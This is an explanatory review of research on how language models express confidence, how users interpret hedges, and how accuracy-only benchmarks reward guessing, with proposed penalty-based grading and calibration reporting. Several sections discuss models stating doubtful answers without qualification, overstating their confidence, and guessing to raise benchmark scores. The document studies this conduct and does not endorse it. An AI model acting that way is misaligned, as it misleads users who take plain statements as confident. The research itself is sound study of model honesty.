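In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from token probabilities. In two experiments, they showed 301 people in the United States the answers, but not the model's confidence, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

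In the first experiment, readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60 for each model, while the models' own confidence had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers also trusted the multiple-choice answers too much. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the researchers chose questions that covered the full range of each model's confidence. Still, all three models were post-trained, so much of the information about doubtful answers remained after post-training but was missing from the text.

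The second experiment used modified explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by long reasoning, short reasoning or none. More confident wording and longer explanations both raised readers' trust, but long explanations didn't help readers judge the answers. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

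Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. They lacked the knowledge to find the right answer even when warned that the model's was doubtful.

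### Hedged, plain and confident wording

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In two of these groups, half the answers contained a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but…"). The table shows how often people answered correctly.

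| Group | All questions | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI system, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI system, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI system, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by 9 points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect, which may be due to chance. Even with hedges, people did no better than those without an AI system, but the system was wrong half the time, which is unusually often.

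Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so the improvement can't have come from people learning which answers to doubt. Much of it appeared even on answers without a hedge. When the system was wrong, people who never saw hedges were right 33.0% of the time. People in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time when the wrong answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. Seeing some hedges apparently made people more careful in general. It also made them less willing to use the system, with a rating of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges.

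People don't need confident wording to trust an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people the openings of answers to questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a confident opening such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

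The researchers then had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a similar game, with feedback after each round. In one group, the system always worded right answers confidently and always hedged wrong ones, and people made the best choice 97% of the time. In a second group, the system gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. People made the best choice 76% of the time in the unreliable rounds and only 86% later, although the wording had become reliable. In a third group, the system hedged five right answers. People scored 66% at first but recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence harmed people's choices for longer than early underconfidence did. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

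Zhou and colleagues also examined preference training as a possible source of confident wording. In four public datasets of human preferences, hedges were slightly more common in rejected replies (5.0%) than in chosen ones (4.5%), as were expressions of certainty (2.95% and 2.72%). A reward model trained on these data gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to confident ones and −1.86 to hedged ones. The raters therefore seem to have disliked hedges more than they liked confident phrases. But since users trust plain statements about as much as confident ones, a model that learns to drop its hedges will still sound certain to them.

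Later studies agree that the presentation of uncertainty matters, but they suggest that some warnings don't make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking the uncertainty of individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often. The paper suggests that such fine-grained cues increase acceptance of an answer without helping people detect errors. Marking the uncertainty of relations within the answer made people less likely to click on links or search the web, perhaps because they treated the AI's account of its own uncertainty as a substitute for checking.

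Hedges are also imprecise. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* asked native speakers of seven languages what range of probabilities each phrase suggested. The ranges averaged 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower figures than the others for confident phrases, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for the most doubtful ones. A phrase that accurately conveys a model's uncertainty to English readers could therefore mislead Japanese readers even when translated faithfully.

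Stating confidence as a number avoids this ambiguity, but the numbers that models state are often wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. This pattern arises when confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does. As a result, users get too little warning on hard tasks, where errors are most likely.

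### Why benchmarks reward guessing

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that the way researchers grade models encourages confident errors. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and none by declining, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even if the model has only a 1-in-365 chance of guessing a birthday. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

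Grading by accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

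The proposed remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. Some school examinations have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

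Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. One model can then do well under all penalties by guessing when the penalty is small and declining to answer when it is large. Without a stated penalty, a model that guesses often will do best under some penalties and a model that often declines will do best under others, and developers will disagree about which penalty is right.

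A test at one threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it, but tests at many thresholds reveal much more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and declining t, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. A model with confidence q answers whenever t is below q. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is

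$$\int_0^q y\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\,1 + y - (q-y)^2\,\bigr].$$

Apart from the constants, this is the RLCR reward, which is highest for accurate answers with honest confidence. Evaluators could therefore reward calibration without asking a model for a probability.

Kalai and colleagues tried stated thresholds on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for a high score would have had a reason to reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard improved the score of every model at every penalty. (When errors cost nothing, a modified version picked the better of the two answers instead of declining.)

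The same experiment showed that the models were overconfident. They declined more often as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when it was more than 75% likely to be right.

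### Objections to the grading argument

In OpenAI's summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues argue that more knowledge and web search will never bring a model's accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no available answer. When a search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess. But they also argue that wrong answers are not inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. This is compatible with their proof that calibrated base models must make errors, because post-training can teach a model to decline where a base model would imitate its training text.

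A more serious objection is that "I don't know" withholds information. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. If a model estimates a 60% probability that the patient has condition A, and otherwise B or C, that estimate is more useful to the doctor than a refusal. They therefore judge a text by whether its readers can make calibrated forecasts from it. Using this standard as a reward, they trained Llama 2 7B to write paragraphs containing statements of confidence. The resulting model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

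Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, but defend the proposal as a practical improvement on tests that offer only right and wrong. They also point out that exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." That is a good reason not to attach a number to every sentence, but 60% is still useful to the doctor.

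The argument also doesn't establish how much of the overconfidence in released models comes from benchmarks. It proves that guessing raises scores, and the SimpleQA experiment shows that a useful safeguard can lower them. Neither shows how often developers give up reliability for a higher leaderboard rank.

### What a guessing rate measures

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to measure how often a model guesses when it lacks the right answer. Models differ greatly in how often they guess, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declines to answer. Benchmarks therefore don't force a developer to release a model that guesses, even if they encourage it.

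Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model either got wrong or declined:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate doesn't show how much to trust a model's answers. Two hypothetical models, each asked 100 questions, illustrate this.

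| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and bold | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 94% |
| Ignorant and cautious | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 71% |

The bold model has six times the hallucination rate, but its answers are more reliable. The rate also doesn't show whether either model is calibrated, because that depends on the confidence attached to the answers. The bold model is calibrated if it gives 94% confidence for each answer and overconfident if it gives 100%, but its hallucination rate is 60% in both cases. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, which matters to users but is a different property from calibration.

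### What makes a model decline

A model may guess too often because its confidence is too high, or because it answers even when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 four-option questions based on SimpleQA. The models first had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded each model's token confidence, corrected it by temperature scaling, and asked the model in a separate prompt to state its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for declining to answer.

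The less confident a model had been the first time, the more likely it was to decline the second time. The effect was about ten times as large as that of the alternative explanations they tested, such as the question's subject matter and how easily relevant information could be retrieved. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices,

$$\Pr(\text{decline}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty}),$$

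where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and difficulty is a score based on how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. The confidence at which this probability equals 50% is the model's implicit threshold for answering.

To test whether confidence causes Gemma to answer rather than decline, researchers altered its internal activations. They averaged the activations on 25 questions that Gemma had answered with high confidence, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence questions, and added the difference to the activations while Gemma processed new questions. Gemma then declined less often, and it declined more often when they subtracted the difference instead.

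This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it declines to answer, but that may not be confidence alone. Kumaran and colleagues chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The difference they added may therefore include a general readiness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer. The causal test also covered only one model. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined so rarely (4% of questions) that they excluded it from the analysis.

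A model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence, although it was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Correcting token probabilities may therefore not be enough to make a model decline at the right times. If post-training raises the confidence a model acts on but leaves its threshold for answering unchanged, the model will answer questions it would previously have declined.

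### Is an overconfident model dishonest or mistaken?

If someone says "I'm 95% sure" but is right only 60% of the time, they may sincerely believe the 95% and be mistaken, or they may be dishonest and privately think 60%. Calibration measurements can't distinguish these cases because they compare the stated confidence only with the outcomes.

In the models tested by Steyvers and colleagues, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could, and classifiers can extract further signs of error from a model's activations. Such internal evidence of doubt doesn't prove that a model is dishonest, because a model can contain information without believing what it implies. Similarly, a doctor who hasn't noticed a tumour on an X-ray isn't lying if she tells the patient that all is well.

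Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models use information about their own uncertainty when they have the option to decline. The models tested by Kalai and colleagues declined more often when the instructions set a larger penalty for errors. If a model answers a question when errors carry no penalty but declines it when they are heavily penalized, it has in some sense registered that its answer was doubtful. Stating that answer without qualification, as it did under the first instructions, therefore overstated its confidence.

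A guess that is acceptable in a benchmark can mislead a chatbot user, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. None of these experiments shows such an intention. Examiners know that students guess, so they aren't deceived by a bluff, but chatbot users haven't agreed to those rules and treat plain statements as confident.

All four models still answered too often when the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or the equivalent, so they either overestimated their chances of being correct or failed to use those estimates when deciding whether to answer. Bluffing therefore seems to be only part of the reason current models answer too often. Clear instructions about the penalty for wrong answers can reduce bluffing, but correcting the models' mistakes about when to answer requires better-calibrated confidence.

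### What developers ask for and what they report

OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is. The ranking is still more demanding than accuracy, which treats no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad. A developer that reports only accuracy therefore can't show whether its model follows the ranking.

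Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine model families and found no calibration results. Their review included GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after its own researchers had published the grading argument. It doesn't cover later releases. Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience give some information about how a model handles missing knowledge, but they can't replace calibration results.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose reporting a calibration score with every benchmark result, in an extra column on leaderboards. They also want paper reviewers to treat a missing score as a flaw, much like missing training details. Evaluators should state whether they measured token probabilities, stated confidence or behaviour such as hedging. The extra column would add information about calibration, and it could be combined with penalties for wrong answers, which would change which model ranks first.

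Evaluators should report the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE, which is easy to game on its own. They would also have to publish their prompts, since Kim and Kang found that the text before an answer can reverse which kind of confidence looks better calibrated. For essays and other open-ended replies, researchers still disagree about what counts as correct and which confidence to measure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that this disagreement is no reason to delay reporting calibration on the many benchmarks that already mark each answer right or wrong.

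### The case against constant hedging

Developers could easily reduce overconfidence by training a model to hedge every answer, much as a forecaster could always state the long-run average. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count such uniform hedging as a calibration failure too, because it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

Randomly placed hedges improved users' accuracy in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the system was wrong on half of the questions, and the benefit may not hold for more accurate systems. First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by about 8 points when the system's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 points when the answer was right. For impersonal hedges, the gain was about 15 points and the loss about 12. If these effects stayed the same for a better system, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once the system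 was right more than roughly 70% of the time, and impersonal hedges once it was right more than about 57% of the time. These estimates are imprecise and ignore the extra care that people took with unhedged answers, but many current systems are far more accurate than either threshold on everyday questions.

Users might also stop noticing hedges that appear in every reply, and the lower ratings in the same experiment suggest that they might stop using the system. Kim and colleagues therefore advise regulators against blanket requirements to express uncertainty, at least until there is more research, and urge developers to test their wording on users before release. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models should hedge unprompted when their confidence is low and use plain statements only when it is high. Users already interpret plain statements as confident, so they wouldn't have to learn anything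 new, but the model would have to identify which of its answers need a hedge.
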